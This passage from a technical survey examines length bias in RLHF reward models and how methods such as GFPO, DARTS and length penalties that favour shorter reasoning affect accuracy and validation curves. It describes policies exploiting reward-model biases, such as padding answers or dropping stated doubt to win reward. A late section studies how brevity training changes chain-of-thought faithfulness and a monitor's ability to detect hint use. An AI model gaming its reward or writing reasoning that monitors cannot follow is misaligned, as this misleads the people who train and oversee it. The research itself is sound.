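At β = 0.04, a lead of 0.41 would multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 25,000. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula shows how a slight skew in the data can greatly change the outputs.

### How much of the improvement was length

In the founding study, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO (β = 0.04) on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions, with preferences based on upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was instructed to write both the better and the worse replies.

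To separate the effect of length from other improvements, "A Long Way to Go" (Singhal et al., 2023) sorted outputs into bins of 20 tokens and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. The rest of the overall reward gain came from outputs moving into longer bins.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output, before → after (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
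| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

(The win rates are against the starting model, with language models as judges.)

The 98% for WebGPT is unreliable because few outputs from before and after training fell into the same length bins. The share was still 85% with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the outputs closer in length. Stack's figure may be lower partly because its outputs were already near the length limit before training. The method also counts any improvement that comes with longer outputs as an effect of length, so it can't distinguish padding from useful detail.

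The last row comes from a second experiment, in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y) / L − 1|

This reward is highest at a target length L, set between 120 and 250 tokens. It reproduced nearly all of the improvement from the learned rewards.

Even if the judges preferred longer answers, that preference can't fully explain the win rates. On WebGPT, the length-only reward produced outputs averaging 118 tokens, about half as long as those from the learned reward, yet the win rates were nearly equal. Picking the longest of eight outputs from the starting model gave 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetition, so the model must be more descriptive to reach the target length. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on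 RLCD but hardly changed on Stack.

They also tried to limit the growth in output length during training by strengthening the KL penalty, rescaling rewards, penalising length and removing long outputs. On WebGPT, the methods that worked reduced the average length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. Outputs were still longer than the starting model's in every setting, and several runs failed to raise the reward.

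The preference data favoured long answers less strongly than the reward models did. Always choosing the longer answer would match the labels 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on the same datasets. Singhal and colleagues attributed this difference to how reward models learn. The models never became confident on most pairs. When they did, they mostly favoured the longer answer, including on many pairs that they got wrong.

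### Balancing the pairs

The most direct correction is to remove the skew from the data. Singhal and colleagues grouped preference pairs by difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded pairs until the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one in each group.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% → 52.6% | 70.0% → 61.9% | 80.0% → 73.1% |
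| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| Output length after RLHF (tokens) | Training failed | 257 → 148 | 94 → 82 |
| Win rate against ordinary RLHF | – | 57% | 44% |

On Stack, balancing the preference data by length gave shorter and better answers. On WebGPT, it produced a reward model barely more accurate than chance, and on RLCD, it lowered accuracy without removing much of the length bias.

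A gentler version comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*. If f⁺ is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer is at least as long as the other, and f⁻ is the rest, they sample the first kind with probability

e^(f⁺/τ) / (e^(f⁺/τ) + e^(f⁻/τ))

With f⁺ = 60% and τ = 1, the share falls to 55%, and a larger τ brings it closer to half. A τ below about 0.5 would make the skew worse. The formula balances only the number of pairs, so the reward model can still learn to favour long answers if preferred answers are 200 tokens longer when they are longer but only 20 tokens shorter when they are shorter.

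### Subtracting a length term

Another option is to leave the data alone and correct the score:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − λ · len(y)

λ is hard to choose because a small value leaves some of the bias in place and a large one rewards answers for being too short.

It also matters where the subtraction happens. Zhang, Liu and colleagues put a length term inside the reward model's training loss and subtract the same term again when scoring:

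loss = −log σ(R(y_w) − R(y_l) − ρ · (len(y_w) − len(y_l)))

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the other one, and σ converts a score difference into a probability. In principle, a flexible reward model could cancel this correction by adding ρ · len(y) to its own scores, and the later subtraction would then return the original biased reward. They report worse results with ρ = 0, so their small reward models probably don't cancel it fully.

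*Loose lips sink ships*, by Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), avoids length bias by training a separate model to capture it. The main reward model has 7 billion parameters and the separate one has 560 million, and they are trained together so that their combined score predicts human preferences. Random noise is added to the small model's input, so it can learn little beyond length. Because the small model's score already accounts for length, training pushes the main model less toward learning it. Reinforcement learning then uses only the main model.

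### Fitting a curve

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that their reward models' scores rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. A penalty with a single λ doesn't fit this pattern because it subtracts the same amount for every token. Suppose the length bonus reaches 1 point at 100 tokens and stays there. A penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens would be right for short answers, but it would subtract 4 points from a 400-token answer whose bonus was only 1 point.

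Their method trains a small network f to predict the reward from length alone, r̂ = f(len(y)), by maximising the size of the correlation between r̂ and the actual reward r. It then trains the reward model to predict preferences while staying uncorrelated with that curve:

loss = −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) + |corr(r, r̂)|

The two networks take turns, eight steps each, so the curve keeps up with the reward model as the bias changes shape.

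Overall accuracy hides what this does, so Zhao and colleagues split the test pairs by which answer was longer:

| Reward model | Accuracy, preferred answer longer | Accuracy, preferred answer shorter | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, curve removed | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, curve removed | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

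When people preferred the shorter answer, the ordinary Gemma model did worse than chance. Zhao and colleagues then used the reward models to relabel preference pairs and trained on those pairs directly. With the corrected Qwen model, the average answer fell from 254 tokens to 174, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%.

### Length bias in newer reward models

Developers have known about the problem for years, and some now curate their data to avoid it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them near the top of a public leaderboard. For each school-level maths problem, they prepared a concise correct answer of about 170 words, a padded correct answer of about 480 and a wrong answer of about 180. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct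 answer is concise or padded.

All five models were biased, but in different directions. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, favoured padding. Several newer ones penalised it, so a concise wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one. Fein and colleagues suggest that the curation overcorrected.

The direction of the bias also depends on the prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is one of the models that Fein and colleagues describe as overcorrected, but Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Bias Substitution* that its scores on general chat prompts still rose slightly with length. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.13.

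The qualification "among answers to the same prompt" matters because GRPO compares only those answers. Lamparth and colleagues tested a method by Zeyu Huang and colleagues that fits a smooth curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it. Across the whole set of chat answers, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but within prompts it rose from 0.10 to 0.12. A developer who checked only the correlation across all answers could therefore believe the bias was gone when the training signal had become slightly more biased.

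Fein and colleagues' own correction did better on this measure, reducing the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. They find the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones and remove it before the model computes a score.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A correction that successfully controls length can still cause other problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO and the Skywork reward model, subtracting λ points from the reward per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

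| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-ended accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate on open-ended questions. A developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have missed this. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so RLHF in general isn't the cause.

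Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Expressing doubt takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a model under pressure to be brief can easily keep its reward up by leaving out doubt. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test whether optimising for confidence caused the errors. Confidence rose much less than accuracy fell, and the loss of accuracy varied considerably between seeds. The experiment used one reward model and one set of prompts.

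A simplified model in the same paper shows when to expect the effect. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, and the three follow a joint normal distribution in the starting model's answers. Removing length from the reward then changes the trained model's averages by

change in confidence = − Cov(length, confidence) / β

change in quality = − Cov(length, quality) / β

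If the starting model's short answers are more confident than its long ones, the first covariance is negative and confidence rises. If its long answers are better, quality falls. Both covariances are properties of the starting model, so testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers can't reveal them. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for reward-model biases and found that none reported enough about the trained policy to rule out substitution.

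### When people have good reason to prefer the longer answer

The second formula points to a problem with most of these corrections. They aim for a reward that is uncorrelated with length, which is the right target only if length is unrelated to quality. Shen and colleagues treat annotators' preference for long answers as a distortion of what people really want. Zhao and colleagues are less sure, and note that people often value explanations with supporting evidence and sometimes explicitly ask for detail.

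To find out what judges respond to, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 write answers in different styles and compare them with its ordinary answers. Repeating an answer three times lowered its win rate below 50%, and adding loosely related material also lowered the win rate. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. GPT-4 therefore seems to reward added information more than length itself. This is evidence about one language model as a judge, and people may tire of detail sooner.

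There is also evidence that length corrections can remove something people wanted. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the data by length more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. A model trained with the balanced reward gave answers averaging 125 tokens, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning, and a GPT-4o judge preferred the uncorrected model. Bu and colleagues got better results when they let the weight on length vary with the prompt. The judge preferred that model's answers, which averaged 228 tokens, to the uncorrected model's, which averaged 261.

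Fein and colleagues use a more defensible target than zero correlation between length and score, which is that length alone shouldn't change the score when correctness stays fixed. This is easy to apply to maths problems, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to essays or advice, because someone still has to decide which extra sentences were worth reading.

### When both biases occur in one run

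If a reward favours long answers and a collection rule drops them, the two biases could offset each other, making both harder to detect. None of the experiments above measures this, and most of what follows is inferred from how the two mechanisms work.

In one attempt to limit length growth, Singhal and colleagues replaced every output above a length threshold with a random one from the same batch while training on WebGPT. Answers grew from 100 tokens to 127, compared with 230 without this replacement. The reward model was as biased as before, so the change in length alone would not have shown how biased it was.

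The earlier two-length example, in which the system keeps only a fifth of the long outputs, shows how far the masking could go. Suppose now that short and long outputs are equally good, but the reward model gives short ones 0.5 and long ones 0.7. With all the outputs, the push towards length is 0.05. With only the outputs that are kept, and their mean reward as the baseline, the push is 0.028, so selection slows the growth in length without stopping it. If the baseline is instead 0.45, slightly below that mean, the push is zero. A PPO critic could produce such a baseline if its predictions lag behind rising rewards.

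The average length can stay flat while both biases harm the model, because they can affect different prompts. Suppose padding lengthens answers to easy prompts from 200 to 300 tokens, while answers to an equal number of hard prompts shrink from 2,000 to 1,900 because the system drops the slowest answers. The average stays at 1,100, although both kinds of answer have become worse.

In some runs the biases might reinforce each other. If a trainer mixes chat prompts scored by a reward model with long maths problems scored by a program, the chat answers will usually finish first. A rule that favours fast outputs then fills the batch with chat prompts, for which the reward model gives longer answers higher scores.

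Masking also makes it harder to tell why answers get longer after a repair. When a team stops cancelling slow outputs, answers may lengthen sharply, and the team may blame the new scheduler even though the change has only exposed a bias in the reward. Fein and colleagues scored padded and unpadded versions of the same answers, which tests the reward model without involving the scheduler.

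## Favouring short answers on purpose

Most of the rules described so far favour short outputs as a side effect of saving time. Some developers train for shorter answers on purpose. Their best argument is that when a model answers the same question several times, its shorter answers are usually more accurate. Training on those answers could improve the model as well as speed it up.

### Length and correctness for the same question

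In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues had four reasoning models answer each question 20 times. They then compared three of the answers: the one with the shortest reasoning, the one with the longest, and one chosen at random. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on three sets of competition maths problems.

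| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| R1-670B | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

Comparing answers to the same question matters because hard questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of comparison with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. On 72% of the AIME 2025 problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, its longer answers were more likely to be wrong.

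A likely reason is that a model stops soon after it finds a solution that passes its own checks, and otherwise keeps searching. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often mark a change of direction. R1-32B's correct maths answers averaged 95 of these words, and its wrong answers averaged 352. If this explanation is right, a long answer is often a sign that the model is struggling to find a solution, and making it stop earlier wouldn't correct a wrong answer.

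On some prompts the pattern reverses, because short answers skip steps that the problem needs. In the hardest third of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, correct answers were slightly longer than wrong ones for three of the four models (for R1-32B, 8,300 tokens against 7,800) and equally long for the fourth, R1-670B. These averages pool different questions, so they are only rough evidence about any single prompt. In the hardest third of the maths problems, correct answers were still shorter for all four models.

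*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares models trained with length penalties of various strengths, and reports that accuracy usually peaked at an intermediate length. A 4-billion-parameter base model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 when trained with a penalty that brought its answers to about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% when trained without one, with answers of over 12,000 tokens. On AIME 2025, however, the same model kept improving as its answers got longer.

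Even where individual answers became less accurate with longer reasoning, the most common answer to each problem was correct more often. Longer reasoning moved the model towards the right answer but also made its answers vary more. The best length therefore depends partly on whether the user takes one answer or a majority vote.

### Stopping after the first few answers

Hassid and colleagues turned their finding into a voting rule called short-m@k. The system starts k answers to a question in parallel and stops them all once m have finished reasoning. It then takes a majority vote among those m and breaks ties in favour of the shortest.

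With m = 3, the method beat ordinary majority voting at every compute budget on the maths problems and was up to 33% faster. With m = 1, it did well at small budgets, but with larger samples it fell behind majority voting for three of the four models.

This method selects answers for a user by finishing time, and it helps. But it doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't make the model's later answers shorter. In contrast, a trainer applies its selection at every update, and the effects can build up.

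The same researchers also ran a training test. They had QwQ-32B generate ten answers to each of 1,000 questions, then fine-tuned separate copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the shortest, the longest or a random answer to each. Average maths accuracy was 57.9% after training on the shortest answers, 56.0% on the longest and 56.3% on random ones. The model trained on the shortest answers used 5.8% fewer tokens than the one trained on random answers. This was a single round of training on another model's answers, so it gives little evidence about what happens when a model repeatedly trains on its own shortest outputs over a long run.

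### Sampling more and training on the shortest

Shrivastava and colleagues propose Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), which selects short answers during reinforcement learning. The model writes G answers to a question, and the trainer keeps the k shortest. The trainer computes the baseline and standard deviation from those k and gives the rest an advantage of zero.

Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, was trained for 100 updates on maths. The table gives averages over five benchmarks in maths, science and programming. The last column shows the share of ordinary GRPO's growth in length that each rule removed.

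| Answers used for training | Accuracy | Average tokens | Growth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 69.2% | 9,500 | – |
| All 8 (GRPO) | 72.1% | 13,000 | – |
| Shortest 6 of 8 | 72.7% | 12,900 | 5% |
| Shortest 8 of 16 | 73.4% | 12,000 | 30% |
| Shortest 4 of 24 | 72.3% | 11,000 | 58% |
| 8 of 16 with the most reward per token | 71.7% | 10,200 | 80% |
| Shortest 4 to 8 of 16, depending on difficulty | 72.9% | 11,400 | 46% |

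Keeping the shortest six of eight answers is close to what some systems do to save time. RollPacker's short rounds, for instance, keep the first eight of ten answers to finish. Keeping the shortest six barely changed length or accuracy here, which is mildly reassuring about that kind of selection, at least over 100 updates.

On AIME 2025, every version of GFPO scored below GRPO, by 1.6 to 3.9 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the benchmark has only 30 problems, so a real loss of that size could easily go undetected.

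The version that adjusts to difficulty is meant to limit such losses. It ranks questions by their average reward and keeps four answers for each question in the easiest quarter, six in the next quarter and eight in the harder half. On the hardest quarter of AIME 2025, it scored 27.0%, against 26.6% for GRPO, while other versions scored slightly below GRPO. It did a little worse than GRPO on the second-hardest quarter. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that long answers are most useful on these problems, which the model can solve but not reliably.

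GFPO made answers longer in the failed reproduction described earlier. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* suggests that this happened because the filter removes long wrong answers that the trainer could otherwise have penalised. This fits the earlier derivation for cancelled outputs, in which a dropped answer counts as average.

A difference in rewards may explain why the original experiment succeeded. Shrivastava and colleagues used a reward that already gave long correct answers a lower score, while the reproduction had no length penalty. The filter can amplify such a penalty. Suppose a group has four short correct answers that receive a reward of 1, four longer correct ones that receive 0.8 and eight wrong ones that receive −1. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages of the two kinds of correct answer differ by 0.21. If the wrong answers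 are the longest and the filter drops them, the difference rises to 2. Neither paper tests this explanation.

### Keeping the longest answer as well

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARTS*, start from the two patterns described above. For some prompts, correct answers are on average no longer than wrong ones, and the long answers are mostly wasted effort. For others, correct answers are longer, and training needs them. Their system doesn't sort prompts into these types. It uses one set of rules for choosing the eight answers in each training group:

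1. The model writes between 8 and 16 answers to each prompt, about 12 on average. Prompts whose answers varied most in length in earlier epochs get the most.
2. The trainer uses the seven shortest answers and the single longest one, ignoring answers that reached the length cap.
3. If a prompt was allotted the maximum of 16, the system keeps only the eight shortest and stops generating once eight have finished. This applies to about 5% of prompts.

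The group's baseline then varies with the prompt. If the long answer and six of the seven short ones are correct, the baseline is 0.875 and the long answer's advantage is +0.125. If the long answer and only one short one are correct, the baseline is 0.25 and the long answer's advantage is +0.75.

A larger advantage for one long answer doesn't guarantee a stronger push towards length, because the group may contain fewer long answers than usual. The table shows the net effect in the earlier two-length example, assuming that long answers are more accurate and that the model writes 12 answers per prompt. It gives the push towards length as a percentage of the push from ordinary groups of eight.

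| Long answers in the policy's output | Seven shortest and the longest | Eight shortest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 80% | 71% |

Keeping a single long answer makes the biggest difference when long answers are rare. DARTS drops this protection for the 5% of prompts whose answers vary most in length, and selects purely by finishing time. Wang and colleagues argue that even the shortest answers to such difficult prompts usually contain enough reasoning. Their experiment on this rule compares speed, so it doesn't test that claim.

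DARTS trained models of 3 to 32 billion parameters 1.29 to 1.77 times as fast as veRL, with similar average scores on five maths benchmarks. Scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks, rose for four of the five models and fell from 85.8 to 84.4 for the other. In a run with a 14-billion-parameter model, DARTS's answers were shorter than veRL's at first but grew again after about 300 updates.

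DARTS also includes DAPO's graded penalty for answers near the length cap. When Wang and colleagues tried a larger length penalty as a simpler alternative, performance fell by 2–7%.

### Cutting only where every answer is correct

Dynamic Outlier Truncation, the method in *Anti-Length Shift*, leaves a prompt alone unless the model got it right every time. If all 32 answers are correct, the trainer computes a threshold from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their lengths:

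T = ⌊μ + 3σ⌋

The method cuts an answer to T tokens if this removes at least 32 tokens, then scores it again. The cut normally removes the final result, so the shortened answer scores 0.

Suppose 31 answers have 1,000 tokens each and one has 5,000. The threshold is 3,212 tokens, so the trainer cuts the long answer there. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the long answer has an advantage of −5.57 and each of the others has +0.18. Without the cut, all 32 advantages would have been zero.

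The rule can never apply to a group of ten or fewer answers, because no answer in a group of n can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean.

It affected less than 0.5% of answers. The results below are for a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled reasoning model, trained with a cap of 8K tokens.

| Version | AIME 2024 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 15,498 |
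| Full method | 52.2% | 5,151 |
| Without truncation | 51.5% | 6,879 |
| Truncation without the all-correct condition | 47.8% | 5,071 |

Most of the fall in length came from the rest of the training recipe. Truncation itself shortened answers by about a quarter with no visible loss of accuracy. Dropping the all-correct condition saved almost no further tokens and lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, which is good evidence that the condition protects problems that need long reasoning. A threshold of one or two standard deviations instead of three made training collapse.

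The length cap also affected accuracy. A 32-billion-parameter model rose from 72.4% to 73.2% on AIME 2024 after training with an 8K cap, but fell to 65.3% with a 4K cap. On the easier MATH-500, it improved slightly with both caps.

### A penalty set by requested effort

DeepSeek lets the user decide how much brevity is worth. When training DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, its engineers put an effort level b between 1 and 100 in the prompt and subtracted a length penalty that depends on it. For an answer with ℓ reasoning tokens, the length term in the reward is

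r_len = −min{ C_max, k(b) · ℓ / L_norm }

k(b) = k₀ · e^(−(b − b_min)/τ)

L_norm is a reference length and C_max is the largest possible deduction. The constant k₀ is the penalty rate at b_min, the lowest effort level used in training, and τ controls how quickly the rate falls as effort rises. If τ were 25, for example, raising effort from 25 to 100 would cut the penalty per token by a factor of about 20. The trainer compares answers only with others to the same prompt at the same effort level, so a long high-effort answer isn't compared with a short low-effort one.

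The exponential has a simple justification. The best length is where one more token raises the chance of success by exactly what it costs, k(b)/L_norm. If the benefit of further tokens shrinks exponentially, in proportion to e^(−ℓ/s), the best length is

ℓ* = constant + (s/τ) · (b − b_min)

so equal steps in effort add equal numbers of tokens. DeepSeek presents this as an approximation, and real answers can depart from it.

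Raising effort from 25 to 100 made answers 2.0 to 3.1 times as long on eight reasoning benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%, while the average answer grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens. For coding agents, accuracy was less closely related to effort and sometimes dipped at intermediate levels.

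### Planned and accidental preferences

DeepSeek's engineers penalised length on purpose when training the same model, but they also discarded some early short answers to correct the accidental preference for short answers at the start of asynchronous training. The effort level controls how strongly training favours brevity. A rule that takes whichever answers finish first has no such setting, and its effective length limit changes whenever the machines get faster or busier.

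A scheduler that cancels slow attempts, as in T1, does so before anyone can tell whether they would have succeeded. Dynamic Outlier Truncation is applied only after every answer has a score, and the adaptive version of GFPO uses the average reward to decide how many answers to keep. DeepSeek's penalty, however, applies to wrong answers as well, so it still favours short answers when every attempt at a hard problem fails.

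GFPO lets long answers finish before dropping them, so a developer can count how many of the discarded answers were correct, separately for easy and hard prompts. SortedRL also trains on short answers first by design, but it returns to the long ones within each pool, so it changes the order of training more than the selection of answers.

These safeguards take time. The versions of GFPO that clearly shortened answers generate two to six times as many answers as they train on and wait for all of them to finish. Cancelling slow outputs is meant to avoid that wait.

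### Shorter reasoning and the ability to monitor a model

People and monitoring programs read a model's written reasoning to check how it reached an answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training for brevity makes this harder. The researchers trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems, using a fixed length cap, a target length in the prompt, or a reward for being shorter than other answers to the same problem.

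One test measured faithfulness, meaning how well the reasoning on one question helps another model predict the answer to a similar question. If a is the predictor's accuracy, the score is

(a with the reasoning − a without it) / (1 − a without it)

A predictor that improves from 70% to 79% scores 30%, because it gains 9 of the 30 possible percentage points. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. Training with a target length shortened one model's reasoning by about 70% and lowered its score from 38.4% to around 21%. But rewarding relative brevity shortened another model's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

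The losses came mainly from the trained models answering less consistently, which no explanation can make up for. Before training, one model based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on a patient's glucose level, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training, it still cited glucose, but it predicted diabetes in about a quarter of its answers for patients with normal levels.

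The other test was whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a hint in the prompt, such as the user's own opinion, had changed the answer. The monitor mostly still could, because the models kept acknowledging the hint even in much shorter reasoning, but its performance sometimes declined under very heavy compression. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the size of the decline depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's, not on its absolute length. A model can therefore write longer reasoning than another and still be much harder to monitor.

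## What validation scores and learning curves reveal

Developers usually plot the average reward in the training batches and the score on a validation set, a collection of problems kept out of training. Selecting outputs by finishing time changes which ones count toward the average training reward, so that reward can change even when the model hasn't. The validation score avoids this problem only if the system doesn't also select validation outputs by finishing time.

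### Training reward when the mix of prompts changes

Suppose a model solves 80% of easy prompts and 20% of hard ones, and answers to easy prompts finish sooner. If half the batch is easy, the average reward is 50%. If selecting answers that finish sooner raises the easy share to four fifths, the average becomes 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, although the model has not improved. The model still scores 50% on a validation set that is half easy.

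| Batch and model | Training reward | Fair validation score |
|---|---|---|
| Half easy, original model | 50% | 50% |
| Four fifths easy, original model | 68% | 50% |
| Four fifths easy, success on hard prompts down to 10% | 66% | 45% |
| Half easy, success up five points on both kinds | 55% | 55% |

In the third row, the model has lost half its ability on hard prompts, but training reward is almost the same as in the second row. Training reward can also fall while the model improves. For example, an asynchronous run may start in the second row, because short outputs dominate the first batches (as DeepSeek found), and then settle into the fourth, where training reward is 13 points lower.

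Developers who know the mix of prompts they launched can partly correct the curve by averaging the reward for each kind of prompt separately and weighting the averages by launch share. Here that gives ½ × 80% + ½ × 20% = 50% again. The correction assumes that cancelled attempts at a hard prompt would have done as well as the finished ones, which may not be true.

The effect has appeared in practice. The developer zhaochenyang20 (2025), in *[rollout] feat* contributed a veRL library option that starts extra requests and cancels the slowest. In the test run on GSM8K, which cancelled the last 20%, training reward came out too high. The developer thinks this happened because the cancelled requests were typically harder and would have earned less.

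The new code leaves cancelled requests out of the average reward because counting them as zeros would make it too low, but neither method gives the true mean. Suppose the finished 80% of requests average 0.775 and the cancelled 20% would have averaged 0.40. The true mean is then 0.70, but the logged mean is 0.775 if cancelled requests are left out and 0.62 if they count as zeros. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the finished requests only narrow the true mean to between 0.62 and 0.82.

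*Selective Rollout* (2026) describes the same choice for agents. After a fixed number of steps, the system measures how far the attempts in a group have diverged, and abandons the group if they are still too alike. The developers leave abandoned groups out of their plot of training reward because the recorded reward of 0 "is not a real outcome". Leaving them out seems right, but the plot then covers only the groups that diverged. It understates the average reward if most of the abandoned attempts would have succeeded, and overstates it if most would have failed.

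Filtering out groups whose responses all get the same reward also distorts the reward curve. If the model solves a prompt 95% of the time, groups of eight responses that pass this filter average only 85% correct. A team should log both reward and length before applying any filter.

A scheduler can affect the learning curves even if it discards nothing. In SortedRL, which trains on the short answers in each pool of prompts before the long ones, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues saw scores mostly drop as the answers in each batch got longer, then recover after the batch with the longest answers. A moving average that covers less than a full pool would show this as repeated small collapses and recoveries.

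In the first 25 updates of the puzzle runs, scores jumped and answers became much shorter. The same thing happened in ordinary training, while the model was learning the required answer format. This early pattern is therefore not a reliable sign of selection for short outputs, although it looks just like it.

### How validation inherits the bias

A validation run can lose long answers because of a timeout or a token cap lower than the one in use, or because someone reads the score before all the answers are in.

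Timeouts are easy to set too low. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS took more than six minutes on average per LiveCodeBench programming problem on A100 chips. A five-minute limit would cut off many of those answers. How many it cut off would also depend on how busy the machines were, so the same checkpoint could score differently from one day to the next.

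A low token cap in validation can make the better of two runs score lower. Suppose a model solves 50% of the validation problems, always within 8,000 tokens. After training it solves 60%, but a third of its correct answers need more than 8,000. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, its score falls to 40%. A second run, in which selection kept the answers short but the model learned nothing, would still score 50%.

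Some evaluators make the model answer when it reaches the cap instead of scoring the fragment as wrong. Wu and colleagues tested this by stopping reasoning at points between 10% and 90% of its full length. Accuracy rose fairly steadily with the amount of reasoning allowed, so a forced answer recovers only some of the loss. A fixed cap also hurts long answers more, since 8,000 tokens is 80% of a 10,000-token chain of reasoning but only 20% of a 40,000-token one.

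When the researchers stopped the reasoning early to force an answer, models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become up to ten times as long. Capping only the reasoning therefore doesn't hold the total length fixed.

Partial validation results mislead in the same way as training batches. Suppose a validation set has 500 easy and 500 hard problems, with the success rates above, and the easy ones finish first. The running score is 80% after 500 answers, 57.5% after 800 and 50% at the end. If a few hard problems never finish and the evaluator leaves them out without saying so, the published score stays slightly too high. kalomaze's objection to excluding overlong outputs from training applies more strongly to validation, which is supposed to measure what users will get.

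### Running validation to completion

A fair validation run uses the same prompts at every checkpoint, the same number of answers per prompt, and the token cap that users will have. It waits for every answer to finish or reach the cap. If a machine fails, the system should resume the answer from its saved tokens, because restarting favours short answers in validation as it does in training. This needn't delay training, since validation needs only a copy of the weights and can run on separate machines.

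The validation score should be reported with the share of answers that hit the length cap. If 50% of answers are correct and 8% were cut off, accuracy without a cap could be between 50% and 58%. Re-evaluating one checkpoint with a higher cap narrows this range. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports this check on a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, with limits of 32K and 64K tokens. The cut-off rates were similar, so most answers that ran past 32K also ran past 64K, and the higher limit could have made few of them correct.

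Accuracy by length is also worth reporting, but sorting answers by their current length can make the model seem to improve when it has only shortened some wrong answers. Suppose a checkpoint gives 100 long answers, 40 of them correct, and a later checkpoint gives short wrong answers to 20 of the problems the first one got wrong. Those 20 answers move to the short bin, and accuracy in the long bin rises from 40% to 50% even though the model has solved no new problems. It is safer to sort the prompts once, by the average length of the starting model's answers, and keep those bins for the whole run.

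Small benchmarks need many answers per problem. With one answer to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a score of 20% has a standard error of up to 7.3 points from sampling alone. With 64 answers each, the standard error is at most 0.9 points. The extra answers reduce sampling error, but 30 problems are still a narrow test.

### Accuracy against length

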